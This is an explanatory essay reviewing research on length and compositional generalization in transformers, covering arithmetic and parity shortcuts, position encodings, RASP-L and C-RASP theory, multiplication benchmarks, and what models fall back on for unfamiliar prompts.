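Training a small network from scratch on arithmetic or an artificial language takes little compute, and researchers know exactly what the training data contained. They also know the right answers for inputs unlike that data, so they can check whether a network trained on sums of up to 40 digits adds two 100-digit numbers correctly. Nobody knows the right answer to most questions put to a model fine-tuned on old bird names. Length generalization is success on inputs longer than any in training, and compositional generalization is success on new arrangements of familiar parts.

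### How a shortcut can fit every short example

Suppose we train a network to compute parity, which is whether the number of ones in a string is odd, on every string of up to 50 bits. The network could learn the correct algorithm, which goes through the string and switches its answer at every 1. Or it could learn a shortcut that counts the ones and looks up the answer in a table with entries from 0 to 50. If the count isn't in the table, the shortcut answers "even".

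The algorithm and the shortcut give the same answer on every training string. At 51 bits, their answers differ only on the string of 51 ones, out of about 2.3 quadrillion strings. At 100 bits, the shortcut is wrong on exactly a quarter of all strings, because half of them have an odd number of ones and half of those have more than 50. A test on strings only slightly longer than the training data could easily miss the difference.

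Transformers are likely to learn something closer to the table. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can't go through a long string bit by bit within a single prediction. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) points out that a transformer that mostly ignores positions will essentially average its inputs in the first layer. An average of 0.5 means 5 ones in a string of 10 bits, which is odd, but 10 ones in a string of 20, which is even. The network therefore has to convert averages into answers differently at each length. The gap between neighbouring averages also shrinks, from 0.1 at 10 bits to 0.01 at 100.

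Addition allows other shortcuts. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) divide addition into two steps, finding the right pair of digits and adding them with any carry. They think finding the digits is harder. When networks trained on sums of up to 10 digits got 11-digit sums wrong, they had often added digits next to the right ones.

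Carrying can also cause errors. A column whose digits total 9 produces a carry only if it receives one, while any other total determines the carry on its own. Two random digits total 9 one time in ten, so a network that used only the three columns to the right of each digit would lack the information to determine the carry for about one digit in a thousand. This shortcut would hardly affect its loss on random sums, but it would fail on sums like 38,145 + 61,855, where a single carry runs through every column.

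### Position encoding and output format

Attention, the operation that lets a transformer combine information from different tokens, doesn't by itself account for the order of earlier tokens, so designers usually supply the order through a position encoding. In the simplest kind, the model learns a separate vector for each position. If no training text went past position 50, the vector for position 51 is untrained. Researchers can avoid this by placing short training examples at random positions in a longer context. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) reports that this improved results on longer strings but didn't make them perfect, so untrained positions were only part of the problem.

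Other encodings use the distance between tokens. One of them, FIRE, adjusts the attention that the token at position $i$ pays to the token at position $j$ by a learned function of

$$\frac{\psi(i-j)}{\psi(\max\{L,i\})}, \qquad \psi(x)=\log(cx+1)$$

where $c$ and $L$ are learned positive numbers. The distance $i-j$ is never greater than $i$, so the ratio stays between 0 and 1 however long the input is. A longer input therefore gives the learned function no values outside its familiar range. Another technique labels the tokens with random increasing numbers from a wide range. A five-token example might have positions 3, 17, 18, 60 and 94, which gives the network practice with large position numbers.

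The way a sum is written also matters. In ordinary notation the most significant digit comes first, so the network has to work out every carry before it writes anything. Reversing the digits lets it work column by column, as children learn to do. Researchers also add index hints, which are letters that label matching digits, so 42 + 39 = 81 becomes a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1. The network can then find the digits to add by matching letters instead of tracking positions. In the experiments by Zhou, Alon and colleagues, none of the position encodings led to success on longer sums without index hints. This is evidence about what the architecture can learn, but a base model trained on web text will have seen very few sums written this way.

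### Which tasks extend to longer inputs

In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to predict which tasks transformers will extend to longer inputs. They started from RASP, the programming language modelled on a transformer's operations, and restricted it to programs they expected a transformer to learn easily. Their version, RASP-L, has no loops. A program can compare two positions or move to a neighbouring one, but it can't do other arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the input.

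Their conjecture is that a transformer trained to near-perfect performance on a task is likely to succeed on longer inputs if

- one transformer could represent the solution for inputs of every length,
- that solution has a short RASP-L program, and
- the training data is varied enough that no shorter program fits it and then fails elsewhere.

Copying illustrates the restriction on positions. Suppose a network is copying "a c d b" and has just written "c". It can find the earlier "c" and write the token that followed it, "d". This mechanism, called an induction head, works on strings of any length as long as no token repeats. In "a b a a b", however, "a" is followed by "b" in some places and by "a" in another, so the network would have to track its exact position in the string.

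| Task | Short RASP-L program? | Longest training example | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | Yes | 50 | Near perfect at length 100 |
| Find the most frequent symbol | Yes | 10 | Median of 50% correct at length 60 |
| Copy distinct tokens | Yes | 40 | Perfect at length 50 |
| Sort numbers | Yes | 35 | Strong at length 50 |
| Copy a string of two repeated tokens | None found | Various | Failed |
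| Addition | None for the ordinary format | Various | No better than chance with 5 or more extra tokens |
| Parity | None found | Various | No better than chance with 5 or more extra tokens |

The tasks in the table may happen to suit the conjecture, so the changes that Zhou, Bradley and colleagues made to the hard tasks are better evidence. Reversed addition with index hints has a fairly short program, and most networks trained on sums of more than 40 digits could add 50-digit numbers, even when a carry ran through every digit. Addition in the usual order, with the same hints, has a much longer program, and networks failed on long carries until their training data included many of them. For parity, the researchers let the network write down the running answer, so that each prediction needed only one small update. Most networks trained on strings longer than about 35 then succeeded at length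 50.

They also found a case where writing out intermediate steps hurt performance, contrary to the general claim that such steps help. A network did better at finding the most frequent symbol without the steps, which no short program could produce.

One weakness is that "no short program" can just mean that nobody has written one. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* also suggests that a short program may not make a task easy to learn, because large transformers with random starting weights probably mix many computations chaotically.

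### A formal version of the conjecture

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, prove part of the conjecture. They use a more precisely defined language, C-RASP, whose programs count the positions that meet some condition and then add or compare the counts. A C-RASP program can decide majority, which is whether a string has more a's than b's, by counting each letter and comparing the totals. The same program works for strings of any length. Huang and colleagues also prove that no C-RASP program can decide parity at every length.

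The theorem concerns an idealised learner. Let $f$ be the correct function. For each length $n$, the learner chooses a transformer $T_n$ that matches $f$ on every input of length up to $n/2$. Among the transformers that do so, it picks one with nearly the smallest possible penalty for complexity, which covers depth, numerical precision, the size of the weights and attention between distant positions. If $f$ has a C-RASP program, there is some length $N_0$ such that

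$$T_n(x) = f(x) \quad\text{for every input } x \text{ of length up to } n, \text{ whenever } n > N_0$$

The proof works because the penalty stays bounded as the inputs grow, which leaves the learner only a finite number of algorithms to choose from. Each wrong algorithm makes its first mistake at some length. Once the training data includes all of those lengths, only correct algorithms are left.

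Huang and colleagues show that some tasks fall outside the theorem by splitting the input in half and counting how many bits of information about the first half are needed to process the second. For the functions the theorem covers, this number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Majority meets this limit, since a count between 0 and 1,000 takes about 10 bits. Copying 1,000 random bits requires all 1,000, so the theorem doesn't cover copying arbitrary strings. It doesn't cover addition either. Parity needs only one bit, so this method can't rule it out, and showing that it lies outside C-RASP required a separate proof.

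Huang and colleagues then trained transformers on inputs of length up to 50 and tested them on lengths up to 150, using eight algorithmic tasks and 17 simple artificial languages. The transformers succeeded on the 13 languages that have C-RASP programs and failed on the other four. In one of those four, the last letter other than "e" must be "b". People would find this rule easy, and LSTMs had done well on all 17 languages in earlier work, so the results support the view that what counts as simple depends on the architecture.

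The test was slightly generous because Huang and colleagues had already used some longer inputs, up to length 100, to choose the training settings. Still, *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls the C-RASP framework the most predictive account of length generalization so far. The theorem doesn't give a value for $N_0$ or show that ordinary training behaves like the idealised learner.

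### Success that depends on the seed

Models that differ only in their random seeds can vary widely in how accurately they add numbers longer than those in their training data. Zhou, Alon and colleagues trained a 25-million-parameter transformer ten times on sums of up to 40 digits, combining FIRE with random position numbers, reversed digits and index hints. All ten runs reached a training loss close to zero and perfect accuracy on sums of familiar length. The best run got more than 98% of 100-digit sums right, but two runs got almost none right.

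The scoring exaggerates the differences between the networks, because a sum counts as correct only if every digit is correct. If errors were independent, a network that got 99.98% of digits right would score about 98% on 100-digit sums, while one that got 99% right would score 37%. In the runs that did fairly well, over 90% of the wrong answers had just one wrong digit. Except for the two that failed almost completely, the networks therefore seem to have learned more similar rules than their scores suggest.

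Zhou, Alon and colleagues also trained 15 networks from three sets of starting weights, each with five orders of the training data. Changing only the order could make a large difference, but some starting weights did well with almost any order. Larger networks were no more consistent. A network with 5 million parameters reached 80% on 100-digit sums, better than one with 268 million.

Longer training examples helped much more than size. Networks trained on sums of up to 10 digits didn't extend to longer ones at all. Those trained on 20 digits reached 25, those trained on 30 reached 45, and those trained on 40 reached 100. This is what we would expect if longer examples rule out more shortcuts, although the figures come from the best runs.

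Researchers have long known about the effect of seeds. *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (2016) reports that, among networks that differed only in their seeds, only a fraction got over 99% of much longer problems right. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) finds that starting weights and data order matter about equally. Neither affected accuracy on familiar kinds of input, but in the most extreme cases either could change accuracy on unfamiliar inputs by more than 90 percentage points.

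A more recent method trains networks on longer examples of related tasks. In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), networks trained on reversed addition only up to length 16, but on simpler tasks, such as adding without carrying, up to length 32. Of five runs that differed only in their starting weights, some could then do full addition at lengths 17 to 32 and others couldn't. Accuracy stayed low beyond 32, the longest length in training for any task. The method seems to let a network apply training at a given length to a related task, but not learn an algorithm that works at any length.

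### How long the training examples must be

Since 2025, researchers have tried to quantify $N_0$. In *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) ask when two networks that agree on every input up to length $N$ must nearly agree on all longer ones. They replace a long input with a short one that has the same effect on both networks. For example, if both networks depend only on the share of a's, then a string of a million letters with 60% a's has the same effect as a string of five letters with three a's, so networks that agree on the short string must also agree on the long one.

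For idealised transformers with one layer, they show that a sufficient length is, up to a constant factor, the larger of

$$2^{p/\gamma} \quad\text{and}\quad |\Sigma|^6\,\Delta^7\left(\frac{L\tau}{\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

Here $p$ is the number of bits of precision, $\gamma$ is the smallest gap between different attention scores, and $L$ measures the size of the weights. $\Delta$ is the length after which the position encoding repeats, $\tau$ is how far back the network can use exact distances, $|\Sigma|$ is the size of the vocabulary, and $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would contribute a factor of about $10^{28}$, so the formula gives no usable length for a real language model. It is more useful as a guide to what makes a task demanding, and Izzo and colleagues report that their experiments agree with it on this.

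For deeper networks, a general formula is impossible. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, prove that no algorithm can compute a sufficient length for C-RASP programs with two or more layers, even if it knows how large the program is. Their proof uses programs that check whether the numbers of different letters in a string solve an equation. Take the equation

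$$x^2 = 61y^2 + 1$$

Its smallest solution in positive whole numbers is $x = 1{,}766{,}319{,}049$ and $y = 226{,}153{,}980$. One program could accept only strings that encode a positive solution, and another could reject every string. They would agree on every string shorter than about 2 billion letters, then disagree on a string that encodes this solution. No general method can decide whether equations of this kind have a solution, so no method can compute how long the training strings would have to be.

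The problem is easier on real computers because they store numbers with limited precision. Yang and colleagues show that at fixed precision, examples of length exponential in the size of the program are enough, and that in the worst case at least one example has to be that long. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) also proves that if two fixed-precision transformers give the same outputs on all inputs up to a certain length, they give the same outputs on all longer inputs. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* gets a polynomial bound by measuring the length of strings after compression, so a thousand repetitions of "ab" can count as short.

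Most of these guarantees assume that the model matches the target function on every string up to some length. Even for parity, a length of 50 bits would require about 2 quadrillion examples. A network is trained on only a tiny sample of these, so it could learn a shortcut even if its training strings were long enough.

### New combinations

A prompt can also be new because it combines familiar parts in a new way. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) defines compositional generalization as matching the true conditional probabilities both on the training support and on some strictly larger set that contains it. Low loss can ensure the match on the support, but the match beyond it depends on whether the model has learned the parts and how they combine.

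The best-known tests hold back particular combinations from the training data. In SCAN, which Lake and Baroni introduced in 2018, a network must turn commands into actions, so that "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. In one version, other verbs appear in training with "twice", "left" and other modifiers, but "jump" only appears alone. The network is then tested on commands such as "jump twice". The training data fits both the rule that "twice" repeats the action of any verb and the rule that it repeats only the actions of the verbs it appeared with. The recurrent networks of the time did almost perfectly on randomly held-out commands but failed almost completely on the new uses of "jump". Another version of SCAN holds back the commands with the longest action sequences.

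COGS, which Kim and Linzen introduced in 2020, is a similar test that pairs English sentences with formal descriptions of their meaning. Some test sentences use a noun as an object when it appeared only as a subject in training. Others nest phrases more deeply than any in training, as in "the key in the box on the shelf in the hall". Networks again did nearly perfectly on ordinary held-out sentences and much worse on the new combinations.

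In these tests, the designers' grammar determines what a new combination means. The planning application for a bungalow on Neptune also combines familiar parts, but no such grammar determines how it should continue.

### Multiplication from familiar fragments

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (*Faith and Fate*, 2023) used multiplication to test whether language models combine steps correctly. They represented each calculation as a graph of small operations. For 7 × 49, the graph includes these steps: multiply 7 × 9 to get 63, write the 3 and carry the 6, multiply 7 × 4 to get 28, add the 6 to get 34, and join the digits into 343. Factors with more digits produce deeper and wider graphs.

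ChatGPT multiplied two 3-digit numbers correctly 55% of the time, and GPT-4 59%. After fine-tuning on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, GPT-3 was almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy fell sharply on larger ones. Training it to write out the steps gave the same pattern. Training it for far longer did not produce a late switch like the one Murty and colleagues found for English questions.

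Dziri and colleagues propose that the models match fragments of a calculation with fragments they have seen and don't learn the general procedure. To test this, they measured how often the partial computations a problem needs had occurred in the training data, and they attribute the models' successes partly to this exposure. They also predicted which parts of an answer a model could get right without doing the whole calculation. For an output digit $Y$ and some input digits $X$, they computed

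$$\frac{H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)}{H(Y)}$$

which is the share of the uncertainty about $Y$ that $X$ removes. The last digits of two factors completely determine the last digit of the product, so the value there is 1. The models did learn this shortcut, along with others for the first digits and the number of trailing zeros.

Success with fragments doesn't rule out knowing the algorithm, since someone who multiplies correctly also reuses familiar steps, so the failure on larger problems is more important evidence. However, these tests changed the length as well as the combination of steps. The work on addition showed that a network can fail on a longer problem because it can't find the right digits, even if it could carry out each step.

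Errors also build up. If a model gets each step right with probability 0.99 and can't correct its mistakes, it will complete 25 steps without error about 78% of the time and 100 steps about 37% of the time. Dziri and colleagues prove similar results for abstract problems. A model that checks its work could do better, so the calculation is weaker evidence that such a model will fail on long problems.

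### Familiar tasks under altered rules

Researchers can also test whether a model is using a general procedure or a familiar pattern by keeping the task and changing one of its rules. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu and colleagues compared models' performance on ordinary tasks and altered versions, such as addition in base nine. In base ten, 35 + 48 is 83. In base nine it is 84, because 5 + 8 is one nine and four ones. GPT-4 could do some of the altered tasks, but consistently did worse on them than on the ordinary ones.

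A drop in accuracy shows that success on the ordinary version is weak evidence that a model has learned the procedure in a form it can easily adapt. It doesn't show that the model only recites, since even someone who understands bases well will be slower and less accurate in base nine from lack of practice. The errors would be more informative than the score. A model that answers 83 has used base ten, while one that answers 85 may have understood the instruction and made a slip.

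*EsoLang-Bench* (2026) applies a similar idea to programming. It tests models on problems in esoteric programming languages, which people mostly invent as jokes or puzzles, and compares the results with performance in mainstream languages. A model that understands how to solve a problem should be able to write the solution in an unfamiliar language if it knows or can work out the language's rules.

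### Whether the failures are basic

Dziri and colleagues concluded in 2023 that transformers could be inherently limited on complex combinations of steps. A year later, Zhou, Alon and colleagues concluded that the design does not inherently prevent transformers from succeeding on longer inputs, given the right format and position encoding. These conclusions are partly about different things, since Dziri's group tested general language models while Zhou's looked for the best setup for a single task.

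Current models are much better at the multiplication problems from *Faith and Fate*. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models now get over 90% of 3-digit multiplications right without writing any intermediate steps. Frontier models still can't do 5-digit multiplication without steps. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of 3-digit numbers and 8.1 billion pairs of 5-digit ones, so more training on these problems could account for some of the improvement. The limit has moved to larger numbers, as it would if models had more or better fragments to draw on, or if they had learned an algorithm that a fixed number of layers can carry out only for small inputs.

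Small models still make errors on easier problems. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five small models on 16,991 multiplications. Qwen3.5-2B got 66.6% right when neither factor had more than two digits, and 26.5% when both had three. Its wrong answers were off by 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% expected by chance. For 99 × 55, which is 5,445, it would be much more likely to answer 5,465 than 5,455.

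This pattern doesn't look like random guessing. Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model tracks a digit's parity (whether it is odd or even) more reliably than its exact value. The pattern was weaker in two other Qwen models. It was absent from the Llama and Gemma models, but they were so inaccurate that it would have been hard to see. At least some of the models therefore seem to multiply in different ways. Which way a model uses can't be inferred from its overall accuracy, since Qwen3.5-0.8B was slightly more accurate than the 2B model but showed the pattern much less.

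Yang and colleagues cite experiments from 2021 in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on 15-digit sums, all failed on 20-digit ones. Models trained on 30-digit sums could extend to 60 digits. These findings and the results on network size from Zhou, Alon and colleagues suggest that longer and more varied examples matter more than extra parameters, at least for addition.

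Writing out the steps makes a larger difference. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) found that models did poorly on multiplication and division without much reasoning and improved when they could reason at length, using between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens for a single calculation. The RASP-L results help explain this, because written steps let the network store intermediate results. A transformer can therefore do some calculations over many predictions that it can't do in one.

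But the model must also have learned to write steps that work on unfamiliar problems. The GPT-3 models that Dziri and colleagues trained on written steps failed on larger multiplications. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) compares ordinary step-by-step reasoning with a method that solves a problem by repeatedly calling itself on smaller parts. With enough training data, the two methods were almost equally accurate on new problems of the familiar kind. Their accuracy differed greatly only when the kind of problem changed.

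In 2023, Lake and Baroni instead trained a transformer on a long series of tiny invented languages, each with its own word meanings. In each language, the network saw a few examples and then had to interpret new combinations. This method is called meta-learning because the network practices learning new tasks during training. The trained network made very few mistakes on SCAN's new uses of familiar words. This shows that the standard architecture can learn to combine words systematically if the loss rewards it. However, the result is less informative about models that haven't practiced interpreting new combinations during training. The method also failed on SCAN commands that required longer action sequences than any in training.

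## What models fall back on far from their training text

Some prompts differ from anything in the training text more than a long multiplication differs from a shorter one, but the model still has to give probabilities for what comes next. Researchers have observed four main behaviours in such cases: the model may give an average answer, treat the prompt as the nearest familiar task, apply a general rule correctly, or copy something from earlier in the prompt.

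Suppose a model's training text includes thousands of price lists from left-luggage offices, each charging a whole number of pounds per bag, from £1 to £5. A user enters "2 bags: £4.40, 3 bags: £6.60, 5 bags:". The rate here is £2.20 per bag, which no office in the training text charged, and each kind of behaviour gives a different price for 5 bags.

| Behaviour | How the model arrives at a price | Continuation |
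|---|---|---|
| Average answer | Ignores the prompt and gives the commonest price in training, say £6 | £6 |
| Nearest familiar task | Uses the familiar rate that fits best, £2 per bag | £10 |
| General rule | Works out the new rate, £2.20, and multiplies by five | £11 |
| Copying | Repeats what followed "bags:" last time | £6.60 |

On an ordinary list at £2 per bag, a model that uses the nearest familiar rate and a model that applies the general rule would both answer £10, so the training text does little to distinguish them.

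### Retreating to the average answer

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, studied networks that sort inputs into categories or estimate a number. As inputs became less like the training data, the predictions tended to move towards a constant. This was roughly the best answer a network could give without seeing the input at all:

$$f^* = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N L(f, y_i)$$

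Here $y_1,\dots,y_N$ are the correct answers in the training data and $L$ is the loss. With log loss, $f^*$ gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the training data.

To measure how unusual a set of test inputs was, the researchers trained a second, simpler model to distinguish them from the training inputs. Its average confidence is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if it always separates them. They also measured the distance between the main network's predictions and $f^*$, using KL divergence where the network predicted probabilities. Across networks trained on eight datasets, predictions were generally closer to $f^*$ on more unusual inputs.

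Each layer of a network multiplies its input by weights and then adds fixed numbers called biases. Familiar inputs produce activity mainly in the few directions to which the weights respond strongly. Unusual inputs produce activity partly outside those directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer and the biases determine more of the output. In the trained networks, the biases alone produced something close to $f^*$, which explains why predictions on unusual inputs move toward it. Networks that predicted a number with a margin of error also gave larger margins on unusual inputs. This suggests that the pattern is not just a side effect of the softmax. Shrinking outputs would make any classifier look less certain, but they would not explain the larger margins.

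The exceptions included images that the researchers had altered to fool a classifier, which produced unusually strong activity and predictions further from the constant. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs also moved away from the constant, guessing higher ages when the photographs had speckled noise. Kang, Setlur and colleagues suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. An unusual input can therefore activate a familiar feature strongly instead of activating all features weakly.

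Most of this evidence comes from images. The only text dataset was Amazon reviews, and for the unusual inputs the researchers kept only reviews that the classifier got wrong. A classifier is probably less confident about those anyway, so the result is weak evidence about text.

For a base model, $f^*$ would be the overall frequency of each token, and text sampled from it would be a jumble of common words. But a language model usually recognises something about a prompt, such as that it is a multiple-choice question, and can fall back on the average for prompts of that kind. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested this with Meta's Llama 2 7B in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They counted a question as unfamiliar if the pretrained model gave the right answer a low probability. They fine-tuned the model on multiple-choice questions of both kinds.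 The correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D for familiar questions, but were half B and half C for unfamiliar ones. The more unfamiliar a new question was, the closer the model's probabilities came to half B and half C. A second copy, fine-tuned with answers spread evenly for both kinds of question, approached a quarter for each letter.

Their explanation is that the model struggles to learn the right answers to questions about things it knows nothing about, but can still lower its loss by learning what the answers to such questions are usually like. In another experiment, they labelled unfamiliar trivia questions "I don't know", and the model gave that answer more often as new questions became less familiar. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels without regard to familiarity, how often the model gave that answer no longer depended on familiarity.

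Rewards can also determine what a model falls back on. In one version, the model earned 2 points for a right answer and lost 3 for a wrong one or for abstaining. A random guess among four letters then averages −1.75 points, which is better than −3, and the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining carried no penalty, it abstained. All the test questions had the same format as the fine-tuning questions, so these experiments are less informative about prompts whose format is unfamiliar as well as their content.

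### Adopting the nearest familiar task

The earlier theorem about in-context learning on text from mixed hidden Markov models comes from *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021). It treats the training text as a mixture of sources, which might be biographies, recipes and price lists, with each document coming from one source $\theta$. An ideal model works out how probable each source is, given the prompt, and averages their predictions:

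$$p(y\mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_\theta p(y\mid\theta,\text{prompt})\;p(\theta\mid\text{prompt})$$

For example, given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", OpenAI's GPT-3 ranked "Polish" as the most likely next word. The prompt is an unnatural text, since in a biography "German" usually comes before an occupation and not before "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues prove that the ideal model still finds the right answer after enough examples, provided that each example reveals more about the source than the unnatural joins obscure. (A model with merely low loss has no such guarantee, as the altered models in the earlier proof showed.)

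The theorem assumes that the prompt's source is part of the mixture. Xie and colleagues trained a small transformer on documents from five artificial sources, and in-context learning failed when they prompted it with examples from five new ones. An ideal model would also fail, because it assigns a new source a prior probability of zero, and no number of examples can raise that probability. Its weight instead tends to concentrate on the nearest familiar source, meaning the one with the smallest KL divergence from the new source.

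Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied a case in which the ideal prediction has an explicit formula. Each training sequence contained inputs $x_j$ and outputs $y_j$, where the output was a weighted sum of the input's eight numbers plus some noise. The weights came from a fixed list of $M$ tasks, $w_1,\dots,w_M$. The best estimate of the current task is then

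$$\hat w = \sum_{i=1}^M \pi_i w_i, \qquad \pi_i \propto \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w_i^\top x_j)^2\Big)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The luggage lists are a one-dimensional version, in which $x_j$ is a number of bags and $w_i$ is one of the five rates. With $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, the two prices in the prompt favour £2 per bag over £3 by about 6 million to 1, so the ideal predictor answers £10. More lines at £2.20 would only make it more confident. With no lines before "5 bags:", all five rates have equal weight, and the predictor uses their average, £3, and answers £15. An average answer and the nearest familiar task can therefore come from the same calculation, with little evidence in one case and a lot in the other.

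Trained networks follow this pattern only over short distances. In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) trained a 9.5-million-parameter transformer on points from straight lines and points from waves. Given a few points from either, it predicted the rest well. They then gave it points from a weighted sum of a line and a wave. Its predictions were still reasonable when one of the two dominated, but became erratic when both contributed substantially, fitting neither the examples nor any familiar function.

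The same happened with waves of unusual frequency. Frequencies in training averaged 1, and only about 100 of the billion training examples had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. The model still worked on fairly rare frequencies but failed on the most extreme ones. In another experiment, a model trained on functions that used either two or all twenty of their inputs gave intermediate predictions for functions that used three to seven. So some blending is possible, but it didn't happen with lines and waves.

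Yadlowsky and colleagues conclude that in-context learning may depend more on the coverage of the pretraining data than on inductive bias. They tried to train a version that received the numbers as tokens, as a language model would, but could not get its loss down, so it is still unknown whether text models become erratic in the same way.

### Applying a general rule

With enough different tasks in training, a network can stop relying on the ones it has seen. When Raventós and colleagues used up to about 64 tasks, the transformer's error closely tracked that of the ideal familiar-task predictor, and it did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it began to do better on new ones than that predictor could. Somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, the effect of extra training data reversed. Below this threshold, more examples of each task moved the network towards the familiar-task predictor.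 Above it, they moved the network towards ridge regression, a standard method that allows any set of weights. For luggage, ridge regression estimates the rate as

$$\hat w = \frac{\sum_j x_j y_j}{\sum_j x_j^2 + \sigma^2}$$

The two lines in the prompt give an estimate of £2.16 per bag, or £10.79 for five. The per-bag estimate is a little low because the method is biased towards zero when it has few examples, but it approaches £2.20 as the list gets longer.

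The networks that solved new tasks had a slightly higher training loss than the familiar-task predictor, which is the best possible predictor of the training data. A network that had fully minimised this loss would have answered £10. Here inductive bias outweighed a small possible reduction in loss and led to better predictions on new tasks. Raventós and colleagues therefore argue that Bayesian inference over the pretraining tasks can't fully explain in-context learning.

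The range of the training tasks matters as well as their number. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) represented each task as a direction in ten-dimensional space and trained transformers only on directions within a certain angle of a central one. They then tested the networks on directions up to 180° from the center, the angle at which the correct answers are those of the central task with their signs reversed. Networks trained on angles up to a limit below about 120° did well inside that range and worse outside it, while those trained on a wider range did about equally well in every direction. For a task outside its training range, an ideal predictor would have used the nearest direction in that range.

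An angle of 120° leaves little to extrapolate in ten dimensions, where about 94% of all directions lie within 120° of any given one. The threshold stayed at about 120° in three dimensions, where only 75% of directions lie that close, so coverage alone doesn't determine it. Goddard and colleagues also trained 480 networks with different numbers and ranges of tasks. Some only memorised their training tasks, some could also learn new tasks within the training range, and some could learn tasks anywhere. Networks in the last group needed both many training tasks and a wide range of them.

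Similar transitions appeared when the tasks were simple nonlinear functions or yes-or-no classification. But other researchers have found that transformers can fail to generalise even where these results might suggest they would. Goddard and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Hill, Eyre and Creager in which transformers did not generalise to tasks at right angles to those in training, and another experiment in which transformers failed when the inputs changed instead of the task. Goddard and colleagues suggest that the kind of change matters, and that the training data in the second experiment may not have been varied enough.

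In *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes*, an online dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, the optimist describes a one-layer transformer trained on 80% of the possible additions modulo 59, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 59. For example, 50 + 20 gives 11. The network learned an algorithm that also worked on the remaining problems, although many other functions fitted the training data. This is good evidence that training can find a general rule. It is weaker evidence about prompts far from the training data, because each number in the roughly 700 unseen problems would also have appeared in many of the training problems.

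### Copying and repetition

A model can copy from a strange prompt with the same induction heads that copy strings of distinct tokens. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains how two layers of attention produce these heads. If "bags:" and each price in the luggage prompt are treated as single tokens, the first layer adds to the representation of "£6.60" the information that "bags:" came just before it. At the final "bags:", the second layer attends to the tokens that carry this information, "£4.40" and "£6.60", and makes them more likely to come next. If the model writes "£6.60" and then starts another line, that price will have followed "bags:" twice, which probably makes the model even more likely to write it again.

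Induction heads work even on tokens that have no meaningful connection. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines them by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, which are about as unlike ordinary text as a prompt can be. Researchers can measure this by repeating a random sequence and recording how much attention a head pays to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) averages this attention over 1,000 sequences to give each head a score between 0 and 1.

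Models also use induction heads for more than literal copying. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that blocking only the induction pattern in 1% of Llama-3-8B's induction heads lowered its performance on tasks with examples about as much as removing those heads completely. The same heads therefore help a model learn from examples and can also make it repeat itself. They may not be the only cause of repetition, since *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) also describes research that links repetitive output to individual neurons.

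In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) studied when language models repeat themselves. They wrote prompts that called for more facts than exist, such as the opening of a list of "25 colors" in the Olympic rings, which have five. They classed each item in the model's list as correct, repeated or hallucinated, meaning plausible but false. To remove randomness, they always took the most likely next token, although this is known to encourage repetition.

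Small models in the Pythia family mostly repeated earlier items, while larger ones gave more correct answers and more hallucinations. The models also received requests for lists of works by people who don't exist, such as 25 manga by an invented artist. Hallucinations made up about 15% of the answers from models with fewer than a billion parameters and over 30% from larger ones. None of the Pythia models declined to answer. A model that treated the manga prompt as an ordinary list of an artist's work would invent titles, so these hallucinations seem to come from treating an unfamiliar prompt as the most similar familiar kind of document.

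The characters in *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* disagree about what loops imply. The optimist points out that a model stuck in a loop isn't doing anything competently, so it isn't competently pursuing a bad goal. The pessimist replies that the loop still shows good behaviour failing to carry over to unfamiliar text. Ivgi and colleagues' results weaken the optimist's point for larger models, whose failures are more often fluent and harder to notice. The results don't support the idea of a bad goal either, since a model can invent a manga title just by predicting what manga titles look like.

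### What changes the fallback

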